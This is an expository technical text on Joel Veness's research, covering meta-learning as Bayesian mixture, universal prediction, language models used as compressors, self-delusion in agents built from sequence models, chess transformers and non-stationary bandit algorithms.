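A GLN adapts by changing its weights, but a language model's predictions improve over the course of a document even though its weights are fixed during use. The theory of meta-learning explains how training on log loss can produce this improvement. Veness contributed to the theory as a co-author of a 2019 paper led by Pedro Ortega.

Training repeats three steps. The program picks a task at random, generates a sequence from it, and adjusts the network to reduce its log loss on that sequence. The network never receives the name of the task. Consider all training sequences that begin in the same way, $x_{<t}$. They come from different tasks $\tau$, in proportions that match each task's posterior probability $p(\tau\mid x_{<t})$. The prediction with the lowest average log loss is simply the frequency with which each symbol comes next in this group, which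 is

$$\sum_{\tau} p(\tau\mid x_{<t})\,p(x_t\mid x_{<t},\tau)$$

This is the Bayesian mixture. For example, the lever pays out with probability 0.9 in half of the training runs and 0.5 in the other half. Among the runs that start with a payout, 64% have the 0.9 lever, and 76% continue with another payout. A network with minimal log loss must therefore predict a second payout with probability 0.76. Bayes' rule gives the same number, although nobody programmed the rule into the network.

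The argument assumes that the network is large enough to represent the mixture and that training finds it. It also applies only to sequence beginnings that occur in training. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), also co-written by Veness, changes how the training experience is generated so that meta-learned agents become sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge. A standard Bayesian agent ignores both when it maximises expected reward.

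If the tasks are random computer programs, the mixture that minimises log loss is Solomonoff's. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, with Veness as last author, generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and trained networks on outputs of up to 256 symbols. They prove that the training data approach Solomonoff's distribution as these limits and the number of samples grow. They also prove that sampling can favour some programs without losing universality, as long as every program keeps some chance of being drawn. Sampling this way made "interesting" programs 137 times as common in their language.

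Solomonoff's predictions can't be computed, so Grau-Moya and colleagues first tested networks on sequences from random context trees, where CTW is the optimal predictor. The largest transformer (the architecture behind most language models) matched CTW, and the largest LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence step by step, came close. Training on log loss alone can therefore lead a general-purpose network to Bayes-optimal predictions, though the network may not compute them the way CTW does.

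For the random programs, the benchmark was an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff induction, calculated from a shortened version of the program behind each sequence. All the networks beat this bound, and larger ones did better. Beating it is only a modest achievement, because the bound is loose and Solomonoff induction would beat it too. Transformers trained on random programs were also slightly more accurate on unrelated algorithmic tasks.

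Any such approximation faces an objection in principle, which *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical chapter on the theory, traces to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor and always outputs the bit to which it gives the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor does badly at every step. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a stronger conclusion by Tom Sterkenburg, that no computable approximation can keep any of the ideal's optimality properties. A trained network is computable, so it can't be universal in Solomonoff's sense. This may matter little in practice, because a program that defeats the network this way has to contain a copy of it, and few natural sources of data would contain one.

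Grau-Moya and colleagues found a more practical limit when they tested their networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. The transformers' predictions broke down, while the LSTMs' held up best. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2023), by Delétang, Veness and others, had already studied this kind of failure, and it opens by calling reliable generalisation central to safe AI. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks problems by the memory they need, from a fixed number of states, through a stack, to a tape that a program can read and write. The study trained networks on 15 tasks, such as reversing a string, and tested them on longer inputs than any in training.

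Standard recurrent networks and transformers failed to generalise beyond the lowest level. LSTMs also generalised on tasks that need only counting, and networks with an added stack or tape generalised to higher levels. More data and longer training often didn't help, even when a network fitted its training data perfectly, so a low training loss didn't mean that a network would generalise. Extra memory doesn't always help either, because in *Learning Universal Predictors* the networks with a tape were among the worst on context-tree data. Both studies used small networks trained from scratch, so neither measures how far today's large models generalise.

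### Language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues tested how well a model trained mostly on text could predict other data. They used Chinchilla, a language model with up to 70 billion parameters that DeepMind built in 2022. The test data were 1 GB each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches from ImageNet photographs and recorded speech from LibriSpeech. They split the data into 2,048-byte chunks, because the models could handle only short contexts, and encoded each chunk separately with arithmetic coding. Chinchilla accepts only text, so they turned each byte of image or sound into a character by removing its last bit, and added the removed bits to the compressed file.

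The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original. Standard compressors do worse on short chunks, so the table shows whole-file results for most of them. PNG is an image format and FLAC is an audio format.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, whole file | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2, whole file | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG, whole file | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
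| FLAC, chunks | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Small transformer (3.2 million parameters), weights not counted | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B, weights not counted | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, weights counted | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

The abstract has better figures for Chinchilla 70B, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech, and the abstract of the conference version, *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2024), repeats them. The difference is 4.6 percentage points in both cases, and the paper doesn't explain it. It would fit a fixed overhead of about 94 bytes per chunk that only one calculation included, but this is a guess. Chinchilla beats PNG and FLAC with either set of figures.

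The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of images and speech. Its predictions for them were confident but wrong, and arithmetic coding uses many bits to encode data that the model considered unlikely. Chinchilla adapted to pixels and sound within a single chunk, with its weights fixed. The larger model had evidently learned more general ways of finding patterns, though Delétang and colleagues note a small chance that its training websites included some of the images or audio encoded as text.

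The last row of the table limits what one can claim, because a receiver needs the model's weights to decode anything. Chinchilla 70B has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 GB, so a two-part message containing the weights and the compressed gigabyte is about 140 times the size of the original gigabyte. At the rates in the table, the model would have to compress about 950 GB of text, or 1.4 TB of image patches, to beat LZMA2 with its weights included. The result therefore supports the claim that a model trained on text can predict images and speech well given a short sample of the data, but it supports a claim about compression only where sender and receiver already have the model.

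The study also found that each dataset has a best model size. Among small transformers trained on Wikipedia, larger models predicted better, but beyond some point the extra weights added more to the compressed size than the better predictions saved. The best size was larger for larger datasets.

In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024, published at ICML 2025), Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss, Veness and colleagues looked for models small enough to save more space than they take up. They trained transformers on 165 GB of raw bytes from text, images, audio or a mixture, and tested them on 1 GB of each kind from other sources. For instance, they trained the text models on Wikipedia, books, patents and scientific papers, and tested them on text from Reddit. The models took up between 0.8 and 40 MB, and the compression rates below include this size.

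| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pre-trained transformer | 21.7 | 28.5 | 48.7 |
| Bellard's online transformer | 20.4 | 28.1 | 50.9 |
| LZMA2 | 28.6 | 54.5 | 69.9 |
| Best specialised format | – | 26.0 (JPEG-XL) | 53.8 (FLAC) |

The speech rates are higher than in the 2023 study because these recordings kept 16 bits per sample instead of 8. Fabrice Bellard's transformer starts untrained and learns from the file while compressing it, so its weights don't need to be sent. JPEG-XL did better than the small transformers on images in the detailed results, although the abstract lists it among the formats they beat. In the other comparisons with standard compressors, the small transformers won even with their own size included.

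These models beat standard compressors only on kinds of data they had trained on. A model trained on text alone couldn't beat them on images or speech. Including the weights in the compressed size doesn't explain this, since they add at most about 4 percentage points. A single model trained on all three kinds did well on each, but mainly because it had seen them all. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues found little transfer from one kind to another, and a model trained on 33 GB of text alone compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 GB of text and an equal amount of image or audio data. Chinchilla's ability to compress images did not appear in text-trained models of up to 20 million parameters.

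Speed is the other obstacle. The best speech model needed about three and a half days to compress a gigabyte, while FLAC needed less than three minutes. Kipf and colleagues (2026) made compression with language models more than ten times faster, but still concluded that it isn't ready to replace ordinary compressors for frequently used data. They consider long-term archives more promising, because files there are seldom opened and a smaller size could be worth the computation.

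## Why a good predictor can fail when it acts

A sequence model trained on records of an expert learns to predict the expert's next action. If we use the model as an agent by sampling actions from its predictions, it treats those actions as if the expert had chosen them. The expert's choices were evidence of what the expert knew, so the model takes its own actions as evidence about hidden facts, even though they are random draws from its own uncertainty. This error is called self-delusion.

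Self-delusion is narrower than hallucination, the usual term for plausible but false output from a language model. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess is a hallucination, whatever its cause. The model becomes self-deluded if, when it generates the next words, it treats the guess in its context as evidence that Maxwell is the author. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, use "delusion" differently, to mean false answers that a model gives with high confidence. Self-delusion also differs from tampering, in which an agent makes its own percepts false, for instance by altering a sensor so that it reports high rewards. A self-deluded model draws wrong conclusions from accurate percepts.

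### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), which has Veness among its 19 authors, reduces the problem to a single choice. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. A model that fits these records perfectly gives each box a probability of 1/2 of being opened, then predicts with certainty that the opened box contains the prize, whichever one it is.

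Now the model has to choose. It picks box 1 at random and conditions on that pick. If $\theta$ is the location of the prize and $a$ the box opened, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{1\times\tfrac12}{1\times\tfrac12+0\times\tfrac12}=1$$

The model now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, and it is wrong half the time. If it finds the frog, none of its remaining hypotheses fit, because it has already ruled out the only location consistent with that result.

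Intervening, written $do(a)$, treats the pick as set from outside. The location no longer influences the pick, so the pick says nothing about the location, and the chance of a prize stays at 1/2. In general, after an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the two methods give

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

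Only the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ is missing from the second line. The model still learns from what it finds in the box.

Knowing which factor to drop requires knowing what causes what. If opening a box caused the prize to appear in it, the pick would determine the prize's location, but the records would look exactly the same.

Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, had already made the argument with the example of a statistician who fits a model to data and then generates simulated data from it. She would never use the simulated data to update the model, since they only reflect what it already contains. But if she sends them to the source of the original data and gets a reply that depends on them, she needs them to interpret the reply. Similarly, an agent should not treat its own actions as evidence about the world, but it needs them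 to interpret the observations that follow.

Monte-Carlo AIXI and most other reinforcement learning agents avoid self-delusion because their models don't assign probabilities to actions. Language models lack this safeguard because they predict the whole sequence, including actions.

### How repetition becomes evidence

Ortega and colleagues extend the example to a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown payout rates. The best of the five levers pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

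If the model pulls lever 3 and conditions on that action, the odds that lever 3 is the best, relative to any other lever, rise by a factor of 6. A payout then triples those odds and a failure divides them by 3, so even a failed pull doubles them overall. Starting from 1/5, the probability that lever 3 is the best rises to 1/3 after one failure. If the model instead treats the pull as an intervention, the same failure lowers the probability to 1/13.

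*Shaking the foundations* prints three runs of 20 rounds for each method. With conditioning, the model settled on a wrong lever in two runs. With intervening, it mostly pulled the best lever by the end of every run. Six runs are enough to illustrate the mechanism but too few to measure how often it does harm. The runs also fit the stated probabilities poorly. A model that imitates this expert should pull a lever only 60% of the time, even when it is certain that lever is best, but in one run it pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds. The printed runs may therefore come from different settings.

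The intervening agent uses what Ortega and Braun call the Bayesian control rule. It weights each hypothesis by how well it predicted the percepts, then samples an action from the weighted average of the policies suited to each hypothesis. If each of those policies maximises reward, this is Thompson sampling. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) proves that such an agent converges to the right policy under two conditions. The first resembles the assumption that no mistake is irreversible, which Monte-Carlo AIXI's optimality theorem relies on. The second is that hypotheses the agent can't tell apart call for the same policy.

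### Teaching a network to intervene

Ortega and colleagues also propose a way to train a network so that its ordinary predictions treat its own actions as interventions. In each training run, the expert knows the hidden facts and the network acts without knowing them. They train the network to predict each observation using the usual log loss, and call this factual teaching.

Actions need a different training signal, called counterfactual teaching. The network predicts what the expert would do and samples its own action from that prediction. The expert then shows what they would have done at that point, and the network is trained to minimize the log loss on that action. Only the network's own action goes into the history; the expert's is used just for the correction.

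This works because the network's actions depend only on what it has seen, so in the training data they carry no information about the hidden facts. In the two-box problem, the network opens box 1 equally often whichever box holds the prize. It finds the prize half the time, and minimising log loss leads it to predict a probability of one half, by the same averaging argument as in meta-learning.

An earlier algorithm, DAgger, also has an expert correct a student in situations the student has reached. It is meant to help students that drift into situations the expert never visited. Predicting the expert perfectly reduces the need for this help but does not remove self-delusion.

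For a language model, any word in the context may come from the user or from the model itself. The network must therefore learn two versions of every symbol, one observed and one self-generated. A sequence of three binary symbols then has 64 possible histories instead of 8.

Counterfactual teaching also requires an expert to be present during training, but most data on human behaviour are recordings. Suppose the recorded expert opened box 1 and the network picks box 2. The recording doesn't show what was in box 2. A recording of the expert opening box 2 doesn't help, because it comes from a case where the prize was in box 2, and collecting more recordings would never produce one with a frog. The missing information has to come from assumptions about the hidden facts, and Ortega and colleagues leave open how to build these assumptions into meta-learning.

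### Chess, where little is hidden

If the model can see the hidden fact, its own action provides no further evidence about that fact, so conditioning on the action and intervening on it give the same predictions. Self-delusion should therefore fade as observations become more informative. Chess comes close to this case because both players see the whole board.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang, Veness and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million online games. The chess engine Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning for every legal move, and the transformer learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, it predicts the chance of winning for each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction, without looking further ahead.

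The transformer reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with tree search and 82.0% for AlphaZero's value network alone. Against other programs its rating was only 2299, while the version of Stockfish that labelled its data reached 2713. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons why the transformer's rating was lower against programs than against humans. Humans resign lost positions that the transformer might fail to win, its occasional tactical errors may do more damage against programs, and ratings from two separate groups of players may not be comparable.

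The transformer is given the current position but not the moves that led to it, so it can't plan to avoid a draw by threefold repetition. In a won position, it may also alternate between winning plans without completing any. To prevent this, the program plays Stockfish's top move when the five best moves all appear to be winning, so these games involved a little search.

These weaknesses are almost the reverse of self-delusion, since a model that isn't given its past moves can't treat them as evidence. The study supports the idea that a network can learn to act well from a teacher with no private information, but it doesn't show what would happen if the network's input also included its own past moves. A later network, BT4 from the Leela Chess Zero project, also plays at grandmaster level without search, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026),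 but it learned from self-play.

### Does the objection apply to "Compress and Control"?

*Shaking the foundations* lists return-conditioned policies among the methods its argument affects, and cites one of Veness's papers as an example. A return-conditioned agent chooses a target for its total reward and takes the action that usually accompanies that total. Suppose a lottery ticket pays 10 with a probability of 1%, and a safe option always pays 1. An agent that conditions on a return of 10 selects the ticket every time, because it treats the target it chose as evidence that the ticket will win.

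Veness, Bellemare and colleagues (2014), in *Compress and Control*, do condition on returns, but for another purpose. For each action $a$ and possible return $z$, a compressor learns which states $s$ preceded that combination. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each return, and the average is the value of the action:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_z z\,\frac{P(s\mid z,a)\,P(z\mid a)}{\sum_{z'}P(s\mid z',a)\,P(z'\mid a)}$$

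Suppose the return is 0 or 1, and 40% of past jumps led to a return of 1. If the current screen has probability 0.03 among the screens before successful jumps and 0.01 among those before failed ones, the value of jumping now is 2/3. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value. Because it averages over all returns instead of assuming a good one, it would value the lottery ticket at 0.1 and take the safe option.

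The agent still conditions on its action. This is harmless in the paper's theory, which assumes a fully observed state. In the Atari experiments, a single screen can leave out relevant facts, such as the direction of the ball in Pong. But the agent chose its actions from the same screens that the compressor modelled, so the actions added no information about the ball.

A human player sees the ball moving and goes up or down accordingly, so both actions would have good results in recordings of human play. A model limited to still screens would then expect success from either. The objection therefore applies to the method when it learns from a better-informed player, but not to the experiments in the paper.

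In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, an agent based on Lempel-Ziv compression averaged −0.09 over its last 50 episodes, and one that counted image patches averaged 3.29. An agent using a stronger relative of CTW played near-optimally. When Veness and colleagues used the same model to simulate the future for a tree search, the agent never scored above −14. An inaccurate model can apparently be good enough to estimate returns directly but too poor for step-by-step simulation, where errors accumulate. The value estimates are proven to converge only for a fixed policy, but these agents changed their policies as they learned.

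### A compression method that acts

In 2025 Veness returned to the problem with a compressor designed to choose actions. It builds on *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues, 2012), a method for data whose source changes abruptly. The method averages over many ways of dividing the timeline into segments, with a fresh model in each segment. Like CTW, it uses a tree to organise the average. Each block of time either stays whole or splits in half, so the work per step grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

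*Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Veness, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) applies this to levers whose payout rates change at unknown times. Its agent, ActivePTW, keeps separate counts for each lever in each segment of time. Only payouts change the counts and the segment weights, so the agent never treats its own pulls as evidence. To choose a lever, it samples a segment, in effect guessing how long the current payout rates have held. It then uses the data from that segment to sample a plausible rate for each lever, and pulls the lever with the highest sampled rate.

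The aim is to compress the whole interaction, including the actions, almost as well as a code that knows the true environment $\mu$ and the right policy for it. The extra cost in bits is at most

$$-\log_2 w_0^{\mu}-\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log_2 w_{i-1}^{\mu}$$

The first term is the usual loss from not knowing the environment. The sum is the loss from not knowing how to act, and it grows by one bit at each step where the true environment has a weight of one half. The agent therefore has to identify the environment as well as predict its percepts.

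The table gives the average regret with five levers, meaning the expected reward lost compared with always pulling the best lever. MASTER restarts a standard bandit algorithm at random times. UCB favours levers with high or uncertain estimates, and its sliding-window version uses only recent data.

| Algorithm | Change every 100 steps | Every 1,000 | Every 10,000 | Every 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
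| ActivePTW | 11,688 | 3,710 | 1,038 | 256 |
| MASTER | 14,132 | 11,499 | 6,630 | 2,772 |
| Sliding-window UCB | 13,513 | 10,054 | 9,738 | 9,565 |
| UCB | 15,624 | 14,095 | 10,145 | 1,703 |
| Thompson sampling | 30,861 | 24,655 | 14,351 | 3,098 |
| Random choice | 33,319 | 33,405 | 33,160 | 33,303 |

ActivePTW has the lowest regret in every column, although the sliding-window version of UCB knew the average time between changes in advance. With 50 levers and frequent changes, plain UCB did better. (The paper gives the length of these runs as a million steps, but random choice loses a third of a payout per step on average, so its regret fits 100,000.)

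ActivePTW can also miss changes in levers it isn't pulling. In one test, lever 1 pays out 20% of the time and the other nine pay out 10% of the time. Later, lever 2 starts paying out 80% of the time, but lever 1 doesn't change, so an agent that keeps pulling lever 1 gets no sign of the improvement. The standard agent did about as badly here as ordinary Thompson sampling, and a version that sometimes pulls random levers did better. Not treating its own actions as evidence keeps an agent from drawing false conclusions, but the agent still has to try other levers to learn that they have changed. Veness and colleagues leave a full regret guarantee for the version with forced exploration to future work.

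### Learning from players of mixed skill

Douglas and colleagues describe a related error, predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model wrongly infers the player's skill, rather than a hidden fact about the world, from its own actions.

In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time regardless of what follows, and every other sequence loses. Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. A quarter of all games start with a heart and win, and an eighth consist of three diamonds, so two thirds of the winning games start with a heart. A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a heart at the same rate, even though it would always win after a first diamond by choosing two more. It favours the heart because the random players usually make a mistake after a first diamond, which the model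 itself wouldn't do. Kim and Lee's proof that AIQI can fail on recorded behaviour uses the same kind of game.

Retraining on the model's own winning games corrects the error. In the first round of these games, the model starts with a diamond a third of the time and always wins when it does. Half of its wins start with a diamond, and that share rises to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9 in later rounds. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy in any finite game with visible states, as long as the initial policy gives every action some chance of being chosen.

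They tested both errors with small transformers. For self-delusion, they used a padlock with 15 switches, where ten of the code's settings were fixed and five varied. The recorded experts knew the full code, so the model learned to expect the lock to open after its own guesses too. Training on its own attempts, with the failures marked, reduced their measure of this false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18. The model had learned that it was guessing, but its success rate hardly changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%.

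A model conditioned on winning played tic-tac-toe against a random opponent. Two rounds of retraining raised its score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first. Its measured incoherence first fell, then rose slightly above its starting value. The theory predicts a decline in incoherence only in the limit, so the better scores are consistent with the explanation but do not confirm it.

Douglas and colleagues also suggest that developers could preserve these errors to limit what a powerful model can do. That would conflict with common practice, since developers turn language models into assistants largely by training them further on the models' own outputs.

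### Evidence from language-model agents

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found that language models make errors resembling self-delusion, though the experiments don't isolate its cause. The closest match to the bandit example is in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), which reports that language models often repeat the most frequent action in their context, even when it brings little reward. The larger Gemma2 27B mostly avoided this bias but explored too little. The paper attributes the bias to pre-training, which fits the theory, but the models may simply be continuing a repetitive text. To separate these explanations, one could tell a model that a coin toss had chosen the earlier actions and see whether it still repeats them.

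*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model that sees its own past errors becomes more likely to make new ones. The model may be taking the errors as evidence that the text comes from an unreliable author. Removing older turns from the context helped, but asking the model to check its work didn't fully solve the problem. According to a summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect doesn't depend on model size and disappears in thinking mode, where a model reasons at length before it answers. Douglas and colleagues predict that size alone won't fix such errors. The thinking result is harder to interpret, because extra reasoning also lets a model work out each step again from scratch.

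Language-model agents can at least gather better evidence by acting. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) shows that a tool call, such as one that changes a database, gives valid experimental data if the agent's choice is independent of the other causes of whatever the call changes. Rephrasing a question to the same model doesn't meet this condition. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text ends up in its next training set, retraining will only confirm its delusions. The padlock model improved because its data also included the outcomes of its attempts.

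Models trained on real outcomes can still explore poorly. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on bandits, either by imitating an expert algorithm or by reinforcement learning on their own actions. Both approaches matched UCB and Thompson sampling on average, and the models still did well on runs six times longer than in training. But they were more likely than untrained models to stop exploring early and fail badly. One of the experts was UCB, which chooses levers using only the visible history, so hidden knowledge can't explain why its imitators failed. Like ActivePTW without forced exploration, these models could learn from the outcomes they saw and still stop trying the levers that would have corrected them.
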